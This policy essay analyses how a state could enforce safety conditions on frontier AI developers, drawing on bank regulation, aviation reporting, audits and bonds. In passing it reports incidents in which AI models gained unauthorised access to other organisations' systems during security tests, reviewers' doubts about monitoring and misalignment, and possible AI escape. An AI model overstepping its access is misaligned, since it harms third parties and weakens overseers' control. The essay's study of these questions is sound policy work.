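Even a deadline can cause arguments if it depends on when something happened. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January. A 15-day deadline that ran from the incident would have expired months before staff found it. Starting the deadline at discovery would avoid this problem but favour developers that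 don't search thoroughly.

To prove that a disclosure was misleading, the state has to show what the developer published, what it knew, and that the difference mattered. Some errors are easy to prove. For example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", which anyone with the survey responses could confirm. But such an error is little evidence that anybody meant to deceive.

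A selective but accurate statement is harder to deal with. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A court would struggle to call the public statement false, since 1.97 is less than 2.

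A failure to follow a safety framework is the hardest breach to prove. The state must establish which version applied, what it required, and what the developer failed to do. The developer wrote the framework and can revise it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, for example, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons in its contents list.

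Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic for dropping a commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Calvin also objected to a second, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

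Amodei has a point, because a framework written for the models of 2024 would be a poor guide to those of 2026. But a condition does little if a developer can weaken it the week before a release. A backstop could make cover depend on the version of the framework the developer filed when the state set its fee, and let a weaker version take effect only after the state approved it.

Each extra point the state must prove lowers its chance of success. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of proving each of four points: the version in force, its meaning, the failure to follow it, and the developer's recklessness. If the points are independent, its chance of proving all four is about 41 per cent. If it also had to prove that the breach caused the disaster, with the same chance of success, the overall chance would fall to about 33 per cent.

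### A dispute over "adequate" safeguards

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have "adequate" safeguards against biological weapons before it releases a model. Testers try 100 times to get dangerous instructions from the model, and the safeguards stop 97 attempts. The developer considers this adequate and releases the model, but its auditor disagrees.

The auditor points out that attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 3 per cent chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The developer replies that it bans an account after three suspicious requests, which reduces the chance to 9 per cent. The auditor answers that attackers can open new accounts. Both positions are reasonable, and the word "adequate" is too vague to decide between them.

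A later attack using the model would not prove that the safeguards were inadequate on the day of release, because good safeguards sometimes fail. If retrospective forfeiture also requires recklessness, an auditor's written objection would be excellent evidence that the developer was reckless, so developers would prefer auditors who were unlikely to object in writing.

Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever wrote it. This usually helps the customer in ordinary insurance, but here it could help the state because the developer wrote the framework. It would work only if a statute made the framework part of the indemnity agreement, and even then judges might be reluctant to impose an enormous penalty over a vague word.

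It would be better to determine before release whether a developer has met the safety conditions. The framework could require the safeguards to stop 99 of 100 attempts by an outside team using an agreed method. It could also forbid release until the auditor approved in writing. To prove a breach, the state would then only have to show a failed test or a missing signature. But a developer could tune its safeguards to the agreed test without making the model much safer, and a poor auditor could approve an unsafe model.

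### What current and proposed laws provide

Three American states have passed laws that would supply some of this evidence.

| | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a critical incident | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | Disputed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 |
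| Great American AI Act draft | Not enacted | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent | Every six months |

California's law helps prove what a developer promised. A large developer must publish its framework and follow it, and must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of making a material change. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception might well protect a statement like "not yet by a factor of 2".

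New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks, and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Allen's paper for CSIS says New York also requires outside audits. However, the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the Illinois law the first state law to require annual independent audits.

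Allen also criticises the Illinois audits because the state neither licenses the auditors nor sets standards for their independence, and the results have no legal consequences. A backstop law would have to add all three before a developer could lose its cover because of an audit.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that members of Congress released in June 2026, would go much further. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, would license independent verification organisations, and large developers would have to hire one. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, verifiers would report their audits to the agency and could refer violations to the attorney general. Developers could redact what they published, but Allen notes that verifiers would have access to unredacted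 material, subject to trade-secret protections.

The verifier would check whether the developer had followed its framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, so a developer could not pass simply by promising very little. The draft defines an acceptable level, but verifiers would still have to apply that definition to particular models, which could lead to the same argument as the one over "adequate" safeguards.

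A bipartisan draft bill would allow fines of up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois for three years. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the House in July and kept the licensed verifiers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that a revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

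### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available test of how much an outsider can prove. For the first of its two autumn reviews of the August risk report, METR worked only from the company's internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. They tended to agree, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They thought the evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence.

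The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither.

METR had much deeper access for its next project, which measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, interviewing employees about fifteen times and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

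With this access, METR also reviewed the August report's section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but calls it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

That finding is useful to a regulator, but it would not be enough to justify a forfeiture. Civil courts normally require proof that something is more likely than not, and the Ohio bill would require clear and convincing evidence. If expert evaluators with eleven weeks of access can only call a breach plausible, a court is unlikely to be more certain. A duty for the company to give the state its central estimate and range would be much easier to enforce than a duty to act when the true figure reaches two.

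The public could check much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions left the public relying heavily on METR's judgment.

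Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing redacted was important to the evaluators' conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An auditor for a state backstop would need a legal right to finish such a check and to give the unredacted results to the state. The public could receive a shorter version, but people who saw only the verdict would find it hard to tell a justified waiver from a political favour.

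More access may not be enough to prove a breach. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that outsiders can confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Until that changes, the state will often be unable to prove breaches of the conditions that matter most.

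### When a developer would report its own breach

The state will often depend on developers to report their own breaches. Leaving aside honesty and reputation, a developer gains by reporting only if:

*penalty after reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for concealment*

Suppose the state has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a breach by itself, and the penalty is $100 million whether or not the developer reports it. Concealing the breach then costs the developer an expected $10 million, so reporting it costs $90 million more. If the state raised the penalty to $1 billion in both cases, the difference would grow to $900 million. A larger penalty encourages reporting only if it falls mainly on developers that conceal their breaches.

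A conditional indemnity could easily discourage disclosure. The earlier developer, for example, is worth $60 billion and makes $5 million a day. If it reports a breach, the state bans it from operating for 30 days, which costs it $150 million. If it says nothing, and the breach would be discovered only if there were a disaster, the threat of retrospective forfeiture costs it an expected $30 million a year when enforcement is certain, so it keeps quiet.

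Reporting would be cheaper than concealment if the ban lasted less than six days. But if the developer thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the state would enforce the forfeiture, the expected cost of concealment falls to $6 million, and even a two-day ban would be too long. So if developers expect the state to grant waivers, it has to be very lenient to those that confess.

The state can also raise the chance of discovery. The June draft would protect employees who report violations, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. If these protections raised the chance from 10 to 30 per cent, a developer facing a $100 million penalty for concealment would report a breach as long as the penalty for a reported breach was below $30 million.

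Leniency, however, can make deliberate breaches profitable. In an earlier example, a developer gained $35 million by skipping a safety test. If it could confess and accept a five-day ban costing $25 million, it would still be $10 million better off. Reduced penalties should therefore apply only to accidental breaches, or the developer should have to give up whatever it gained.

Developers also decide how hard to look for breaches. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, and the company found no other incidents as serious. A regulator that penalized every discovered incident would have treated Anthropic more harshly than a company that had never searched. The conditions should require developers to keep records and search them, so that failing to search is a breach.

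### How aviation protects people who report

American aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. NASA removes names and other identifying details. Pilots and air traffic controllers send in tens of thousands of reports a year, many describing near misses the FAA would otherwise never hear about.

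The protection has strict limits, which the FAA sets out in its advisory circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
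- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

NASA does not anonymise reports about accidents and crimes, and passes them to the authorities.

These exclusions would suit an AI backstop quite well. Under the first, a developer that deliberately skipped a test could not escape forfeiture by confessing. The second would protect reports of near misses but not confessions made after a disaster. The 10-day limit starts when the pilot should have known of a problem, so ignoring it does not extend the limit.

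Anonymity would work much less well for AI developers than for pilots. There are only a few frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of American pilots, so a description of an incident would often reveal which developer was involved. The FAA's separate voluntary disclosure programme for airlines and other companies is a better model because it does not depend on secrecy. A company can avoid a fine if it reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns about it, stops it immediately and makes a lasting repair.

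For AI, Allen recommends a voluntary, anonymous database for ordinary incidents and compulsory reporting for severe ones, as do Trout and colleagues. Allen suggests that the law could protect the compulsory reports from freedom-of-information requests and from discovery, in which opponents in a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. This would encourage candour but could also hide a breach from victims. A backstop would need an exception giving the body that decides on forfeiture access to the reports.

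Allen thinks that most AI incidents are safer to disclose than software vulnerabilities, because they give attackers little help. This is true when a chatbot invents a medical billing code. But a report on how somebody got around a model's biological safeguards could be very useful to the next attacker, so the state would have to keep some of the most important reports secret.

### Who should choose the verifier

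The law professor Gabriel Weil objects to letting developers choose and pay their own verifiers. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies selling securities could shop around for a favourable rating, which gave rating agencies an incentive to be lenient. An AI verifier that wants repeat business from a developer has the same incentive.

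Supporters of private verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which charges manufacturers to test their electrical products. Weil replies that the company built its reputation while working for fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Customers also want safe appliances because they are the ones at risk, whereas much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never bought the product.

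Allen replies that, unlike the rating agencies, AI verifiers would need a public licence, which they could lose. The Connecticut and Ohio measures would also stop verifiers' staff from owning shares in, or working for, the companies they verify. Ohio's bill would remove a developer's protection if the developer had misled its verifier. Allen adds that an insurer relying on a verifier's work would still have its own money at risk.

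This answers only part of the objection. The rule against misleading a verifier does not help when the verifier knows the facts and chooses to be lenient, and a ban on owning shares does not remove the pressure to keep a customer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, though it received free use of the company's models. The June draft would also give verifiers immunity from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, so a lenient verifier would risk little beyond its licence and reputation.

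Weil doubts that the threat of losing a licence would be enough, because a government with the expertise to police verifiers could do the verification itself. This overstates the expertise needed, since an agency could recheck a sample of audits with far fewer experts than it would need to conduct them all. The June draft would authorise $100 million a year for the agency, which could pay for a good deal of checking.

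Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance and let the insurers assess them. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the resulting claims. But Weil concedes that insurers would have little reason to assess the most extreme risks accurately, because they could not pay for the resulting disaster anyway. In the illustrative scheme, the insurers and the industry pool pay $20 billion whether the disaster costs $20 billion or $120 billion. Weil would therefore also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

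The state has the most to lose in the layer above $20 billion, so it has a good claim to choose the verifier. It could assign one to each developer and charge the developer for the work, so developers would have no reason to shop around. Verifiers would then want to please the agency that assigned them. That is an improvement if the agency wants to find breaches, but it may not want to if the developer supplies models to the rest of the government.

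## Ways to make the threat more credible

Officials may decide not to act even when they have proof of a breach. A government that expects to be tempted to let breaches go unpunished can limit its choices in advance by fixing penalties in law, giving the decision to somebody else, or making enforcement less painful. A legislature can still undo any of these limits by changing the law, as Congress did when it paid farmers who had signed away their right to aid. But some limits are slower, harder or more embarrassing to undo than others, and a developer deciding whether to break a rule will take that into account.

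American bank regulators have tried several of these devices, and the hardest test came in March 2023.

### The rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors

Silicon Valley Bank was the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States and mainly served technology companies and their investors. About 88 per cent of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit and therefore uninsured. Since 1991, the FDIC has had to resolve failed banks in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which normally rules out protecting uninsured deposits. Companies with millions of dollars in the bank therefore had clear notice that they could lose some of their money.

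California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023. On Sunday, Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) announced that depositors would have access to all their money the next morning. They made the same promise to customers of Signature Bank, which New York had closed that day. The law allows regulators to protect uninsured deposits if the cheapest way to handle a bank's failure would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the cost of covering the uninsured deposits at $16.7 billion, which the FDIC charged to 110 other banks.

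The government did not protect the banks' shareholders, and it removed the banks' senior managers. An AI backstop could aim for the same result when a developer breaks its safety conditions, with the state paying the people harmed and the developer's owners losing their investment.

An earlier change in the law probably helped. In 2008, officials used the same exception to guarantee part of a $306 billion pool of Citigroup's assets while the bank stayed open under its existing owners. Congress then limited the exception to banks that the FDIC has taken over, so by 2023 officials could use it to protect depositors only if the bank had already failed.

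However, Silicon Valley Bank was insolvent, so officials only had to refrain from rescuing its shareholders. Enforcing a forfeiture could mean bankrupting a developer that would otherwise survive, which is a much harder decision.

### Automatic penalties

An automatic penalty is meant to stop officials from putting off a decision they dislike. American bank regulators often delayed in the 1980s, when they let many troubled banks stay open and the eventual losses grew. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. It found that regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work with banks informally, and concluded that they could and should have taken stronger action in 37 cases.

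Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action. It sorts banks into five categories by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank that falls into the third category must produce a plan to rebuild its capital. If its tangible equity (a strict measure of capital) falls to 2 per cent of its assets, regulators must generally close it within 90 days.

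GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that the system did not prevent large losses during the financial crisis. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories and 270 of them failed, each at a loss to the insurance fund. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 per cent for 25 banks that failed without first passing through the system. After GAO allowed for the banks' financial condition, the system appeared to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

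The main weakness was the trigger, because capital often falls only after a bank's loans have gone bad. Nearly half of the 270 banks failed after two or fewer quarters below the threshold. Regulators had usually noticed trouble much earlier. For failed banks that had been on a watch list, the median time between joining the list and failing was 631 days. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2011) also found that regulators had applied the rules appropriately but that relying on capital had inherent limits.

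The automatic rules had some benefits that a comparison of failed banks would miss. FDIC officials told GAO that many banks held extra capital to stay safely above the thresholds. Regulators also said the rules helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to give the banks more time. That is encouraging for AI, where officials are likely to face similar pressure.

Regulators still acted slowly on problems that had no automatic trigger. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that regulators had identified concerns at Silicon Valley Bank as early as 2018, but that the Federal Reserve's procedures often lacked measurable criteria for taking stronger action. The Fed began preparing an enforcement action in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later, as GAO reported soon afterwards. GAO has asked for triggers based on other warning signs, such as poor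 management or too many loans to one sector, but Congress had not acted on this by February 2026.

For an AI backstop, the trigger would have to be easy to check and come well before any harm. A missing audit report, a refusal to admit an auditor, or a release without the auditor's signature would qualify. A trigger based on how dangerous a model is would catch problems that matter more, but it would also be wrong more often. Suppose five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the trigger catches 90 per cent of breaches but also fires for 5 per cent of compliant developers. On average, it would catch 0.45 breaches a year and raise 0.225 false alarms, so a third of the penalties would be wrong. That error rate might be tolerable for a one-week suspension that a developer could appeal, but not for the loss of $80 billion of cover.

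Officials can also evade an automatic rule by failing to record the fact that triggers it. Farm inspectors did something like this when they formally noted problems on only a few of their visits. A public deadline makes this harder.

### An independent decision-maker

A government that buys a developer's models, or dislikes its chief executive, should not be the only judge of whether the developer has broken the rules. The backstop law could give that decision to a board whose members serve fixed terms and whose budget comes from fees developers pay. Ministers would need the board's agreement to waive the penalty.

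The bank rescue shows how much requiring several people's consent can achieve. At least two-thirds of the members of both the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards had to recommend lifting the limit. The Treasury secretary then had to consult the president, record the reasons, and notify Congress within three days. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) reports that both boards agreed unanimously and that the process took about two days.

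These safeguards did not prevent the rescue, probably because everyone who had to consent faced the same emergency and had much the same information. They would be more useful against political favours, because officials who wanted to spare a developer that had supported the president would have to persuade an independent board and give a written reason they could defend in public.

A public explanation also has to come early enough to matter. GAO reviews every use of the bank exception, but it took 22 months to publish its full report on the 2023 decision. For AI, the rules could require the government to publish its reasons within a week, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Congress recently required a failed bank's regulator to report on its own supervision of the bank. A similar report after an AI disaster would be useful, because a regulator that missed a breach may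 favour a waiver to avoid attention.

An independent board would be slower than a minister, and voters could not remove its members if they made a terrible decision. A determined government could undermine the board by appointing lenient members or cutting its budget, though it would have to start well before a disaster to help a particular developer.

### A ladder of smaller penalties

The farm conservation cases suggest that officials may find small penalties easier to impose than large ones. A graduated scale of penalties gives them several smaller ones to use before a developer forfeits its indemnity.

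In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite argued for an "enforcement pyramid", in which the regulator starts with persuasion, which should settle most cases, and moves up to harsher penalties if a company does not cooperate. The regulator becomes more lenient again once the company complies. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls this arguably the most influential recent model of how regulators should enforce rules.

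The most severe penalty still matters, because it gives companies a reason to settle while the penalties are still small. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, suggested that regulators can "speak softly when they carry big sticks", provided they also have a range of smaller ones.

A ladder for an AI backstop might look like this:

| Penalty | When it applies | Cost to a developer making $5 million a day |
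|---|---|---|
| Warning with a deadline | A first, accidental breach | Nothing beyond the repair |
| Seven-day ban on operating | The developer misses the deadline | $35 million |
| $100 million surcharge | The developer misses a second deadline | $100 million |
| 30-day ban on operating | The developer still refuses, or the breach was deliberate | $150 million |
| End of cover for later events | Repeated deliberate breaches | Possibly the whole business |

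If the state has a 30 per cent chance of discovering a deliberate breach before any disaster, and a 60 per cent chance of then imposing both the surcharge and the 30-day ban, the expected penalty is $45 million. In the earlier example, skipping a safety test gained the developer $35 million, while the threat of losing a $60 billion company after a disaster carried an expected penalty of only $6 million a year. The surcharge and ban would therefore deter a breach that the threat of losing the company would not.

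A ladder of increasingly severe penalties gives officials several opportunities to issue another warning instead of moving up. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had enforcement powers and did not use them in time. In August 2023, the FDIC changed its own guidance to require examiners to consider stronger action if a bank has not fixed a problem by the end of an examination cycle, but GAO pointed out that they still do not have to take it. An AI law could make each step follow automatically after a missed deadline, unless the board published a reason for stopping.

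Gradual escalation also depends on the regulator getting another chance to act. One concealed danger could cause a catastrophe, so a developer that hides a serious test result should go straight to the 30-day ban and the surcharge.

### Money set aside in advance

A deposit keeps money available even if the developer's value collapses after a disaster, and the state can collect it without closing the company. The developer could place $2 billion with an independent trustee, who would keep it in safe assets and pay it to the state if the board or a court found a serious breach.

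The deposit also makes leniency more visible. Few people may notice if the state never collects a debt, but returning $2 billion to a company that helped cause a disaster will be on the news. A government could still return the deposit, but it would need a very good explanation.

The deposit would cost the developer $100 million a year if it could have earned 5 percentage points more by investing the money in its business. Large developers could afford this more easily than small ones, so the size of the deposit would have to depend on the risk.

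In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil proposed catastrophe bonds for AI, which would raise money from investors to cover losses from a disaster. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them a high annual return. If a specified disaster happened, the entity would release some or all of the money. Otherwise, the investors would get it back when the bond ended.

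The annual return would have to cover the expected loss and reward investors for taking an unfamiliar risk. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 per cent a year and add four to six times that amount, for a total return of 10 to 14 per cent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their payments could support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil suggest the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

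Even $5 billion would cover only a twentieth of the damage from a $100 billion disaster. The bonds could still encourage care if developers with worse safety records had to pay more, and the proposal includes an independent safety index for this purpose. Suppose a bad score raised the annual payment by 4% of the bond's value. A developer with a $100 million bond would pay an extra $4 million, less than one day's profit in the running example. With a $1 billion bond, it would pay an extra $40 million, slightly more than it gained by skipping the test.

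The choice of trigger affects how quickly the money arrives. A court judgment would identify the responsible developer fairly accurately, but victims could wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system taking control of more than a set amount of computing power, would allow faster payment but might not match the harm. Reti and Weil suggest combining the two, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it.

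Trout and colleagues are less optimistic. Investors have to put up the full amount in advance, which makes these bonds expensive, and they provide only about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber insurance market. Investors would also still need audits to know what they were buying, and an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares at the same time.

As a forfeiture penalty, the bond is weaker than a deposit of the developer's own money, because after a disaster the investors lose their money and the developer loses only what it has already paid them. The bond is still a good way to pay victims without relying on the government. It would also be harder for a government to undo, since the investors and the developer have a contract that courts can enforce.

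### Insurers and rivals with money at stake

In most of the schemes so far, nobody outside the government would lose money if it let a developer escape a penalty. The law could change that by making private insurers and rival developers share the cost of a breach.

Trout favours one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, for the main developers' catastrophic risks. A developer could not use a pure captive, an insurer it owns, to meet its duty to insure. A captive would provide little independent discipline because its losses fall on its owner. A mutual's losses fall partly on the developer's competitors, which gives them all the same reason to watch one another that nuclear operators have.

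*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) goes further and proposes that if a developer could not pay in full for a catastrophe, all the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Riskier companies would pay a larger share, based on measures such as the computing power they use and their revenue from AI. If a developer with $60 billion owed $80 billion, its rivals would owe the other $20 billion, and a rival that accounted for 40 per cent of the risk among them would pay $8 billion.

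Before a disaster, this would give developers a strong reason to share safety tools and press each other to accept audits. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption so they can do this legally. But developers might also use safety standards to keep out new competitors, or agree to keep a breach quiet.

After a disaster, the rivals' interests could change. If the state waived the forfeiture and paid the $80 billion itself, the rivals would save $20 billion, so they would probably lobby for a waiver. The law could prevent this by making them repay the state whenever it granted one:

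| After a $100 billion disaster | Developer in breach pays | Rivals pay | Taxpayers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture enforced | $60 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |
| Forfeiture waived, no charge on rivals | Nothing | Nothing | $80 billion |
| Forfeiture waived, rivals repay the state | Nothing | $80 billion | Nothing |

*The insurers and the industry pool pay the first $20 billion in each case.*

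With the charge, the rivals would save $60 billion if the state enforced the forfeiture. A waiver would cause them an obvious financial injury, which would make it easier for them to challenge an unjustified one in court. But a waiver would no longer cost taxpayers anything, so ministers might grant one more readily. A charge of $80 billion could also bankrupt some of the rivals. A cap of $20 billion, spread over ten years, would be more realistic and would leave taxpayers with a large share of the cost.

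Under Friedman's proposal, the responsible company would normally have to use up its own money before its rivals paid. But Friedman considers exceptions for a company that is especially valuable, perhaps because it is close to a major safety breakthrough. Such exceptions would make the threat less credible, because almost any leading developer could claim to qualify after a disaster. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as a loan that the company must repay, which would help. Replacing the owners while keeping the research team together would preserve more of the penalty.

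### Keeping services running without the owners

A continuity plan addresses the government's fear that penalizing a developer will interrupt services it needs. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the FDIC moved their deposits and nearly all their assets into "bridge banks", temporary banks that it controlled. Customers could use their accounts that Monday even though the shareholders no longer owned the business.

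Since October 2024, a rule has required banks with at least $100 billion of assets to submit plans for closing them at the lowest cost if they fail. The FDIC can test whether these banks could keep critical services running. Under guidance for certain large banks, the plans should not assume that officials will repeat the exception they used in 2023. Similarly, an AI developer's plan should not assume that the state will waive a forfeiture.

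The plan would have to give a temporary manager access to the model weights, computing contracts, security systems and customer accounts. It would also have to provide bonuses to keep essential staff. If the model that caused the disaster was too dangerous to keep running, hospitals and other essential customers would need an older model or one from a competitor. Regulators would have to test these arrangements regularly, since a developer that hopes to be too important to punish has little reason to write a good plan.

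In an earlier example, selling a developer after a disaster raised $25 billion, but closing it did $40 billion of damage to the economy, so a waiver was $15 billion better than enforcement. If a continuity plan cut the damage to $10 billion, enforcement would be $15 billion better than a waiver. The sale might also raise more. FDIC officials told GAO that the 90-day closure rule brings higher bids for failing banks because it gives buyers time to examine them.

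Under this plan, more people would have access to model weights, which thieves or foreign governments might want to steal. A government that controlled a frontier developer, even briefly, could also misuse its models. The law should therefore require a prompt sale and forbid the temporary manager from removing safety limits.

Officials could also use the continuity plan to protect the company while leaving its owners in place. To prevent this, the law could copy the bank rule and forbid the state from rescuing a developer in serious breach until the owners have lost their shares.

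### One design, before and after a disaster

Suppose a state combined the most useful parts of these devices in one law:

- An independent board decides whether a developer has broken the rules, and small penalties follow automatically.
- Each developer keeps $2 billion on deposit and has a tested continuity plan.
- The state pays victims regardless of any breach and then recovers the money from the developer.
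- A waiver needs the board's consent and published reasons, and rivals repay up to $20 billion of the state's loss.
- The state may not rescue a company in serious breach while its owners keep their shares.

In January, a developer worth $60 billion finds that its new model gives practical help in making a dangerous pathogen. Fixing the problem would delay the release by 90 days and cost $450 million in profit. The company hides the result and releases the model.

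#### An employee reports it in April

Nobody has yet used the model in an attack. The board obtains the test record, confirms that the developer never submitted it, and suspends access to the model the same day. It holds a hearing within a week. Because the concealment was deliberate, the developer cannot reduce its penalty by confessing now.

The developer gives up the $450 million it gained, pays the $100 million surcharge, loses another $150 million during a 30-day ban, and forfeits its $2 billion deposit, for a total of $2.7 billion. With a 30 per cent chance of discovery and a 60 per cent chance of enforcement, the expected penalty is $486 million, just enough to make concealment unprofitable. With a deposit of only $1 billion, it would be $306 million, and a developer that cared only about money would still hide the result.

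The law leaves the board to judge whether the model's help was "practical", whether senior managers knew, and whether a hospital may keep using the model for unrelated work. But no victims are waiting for money, and the company can survive the penalty, so the pressure for a waiver should be fairly weak.

#### Investigators discover it in July, after an attack

In June, terrorists use the model to make the pathogen and cause $100 billion of harm. The insurers and the industry pool pay $20 billion, and the state pays $80 billion without waiting to learn whether the developer broke the rules. In July, investigators find the hidden test result.

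The board holds an urgent hearing and puts a temporary manager in charge. The owners' shares go into a trust while a court decides whether the company was reckless and whether the concealment helped cause the attack. This is the hardest part of the design legally, because a failed bank is usually insolvent when the FDIC takes it over, whereas this developer may still be solvent until it loses its indemnity. The owners would sue, and they should get their shares back if the court clears the company.

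Suppose the court rules against the developer. The state sells the business for $35 billion, more than in the earlier example because the service kept running, and takes the $2 billion deposit. Rivals contribute $20 billion over ten years, and taxpayers pay the remaining $23 billion. Enforcement recovers $37 billion from the developer and does $10 billion of economic damage, so it is $27 billion better than a waiver.

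If the continuity plan failed and the damage was still $40 billion, a waiver would be $3 billion better. The design therefore depends heavily on a plan that nobody can fully test before a real emergency.

Officials could still be lenient without granting a formal waiver. They could argue the case badly, sell the company back to its former owners at a low price, or agree to a small settlement. Requiring a court to approve any sale or settlement would make the last two harder. Congress could also pass a special law for the company.

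### How much discretion to keep

The best argument for discretion is that nobody can foresee every emergency. As the Congressional Research Service points out, a financial crisis can cost far more than protecting a failed bank's depositors, and officials may have to act before they know how far the damage will spread. An AI disaster could be even less predictable. For example, if a developer missed an audit deadline because its engineers were busy containing an escaped agent, banning the developer from operating that week could make everybody less safe.

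The argument against is that officials may see an emergency where there isn't one. The 2023 bank rescue shows how hard this is to judge, even afterwards. GAO found that the rescue probably helped prevent further instability, but could not separate its effect from that of an emergency lending programme the Federal Reserve announced the same day. Other banks might have survived without the rescue. Meanwhile, large depositors have learned that the government may ignore the insurance limit, which gives them less reason to avoid risky banks.

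Tighter rules may not stop a determined government. In 2010 Congress placed more conditions on the Federal Reserve's emergency lending, but the Fed still lent aggressively during the COVID-19 pandemic and again in 2023.

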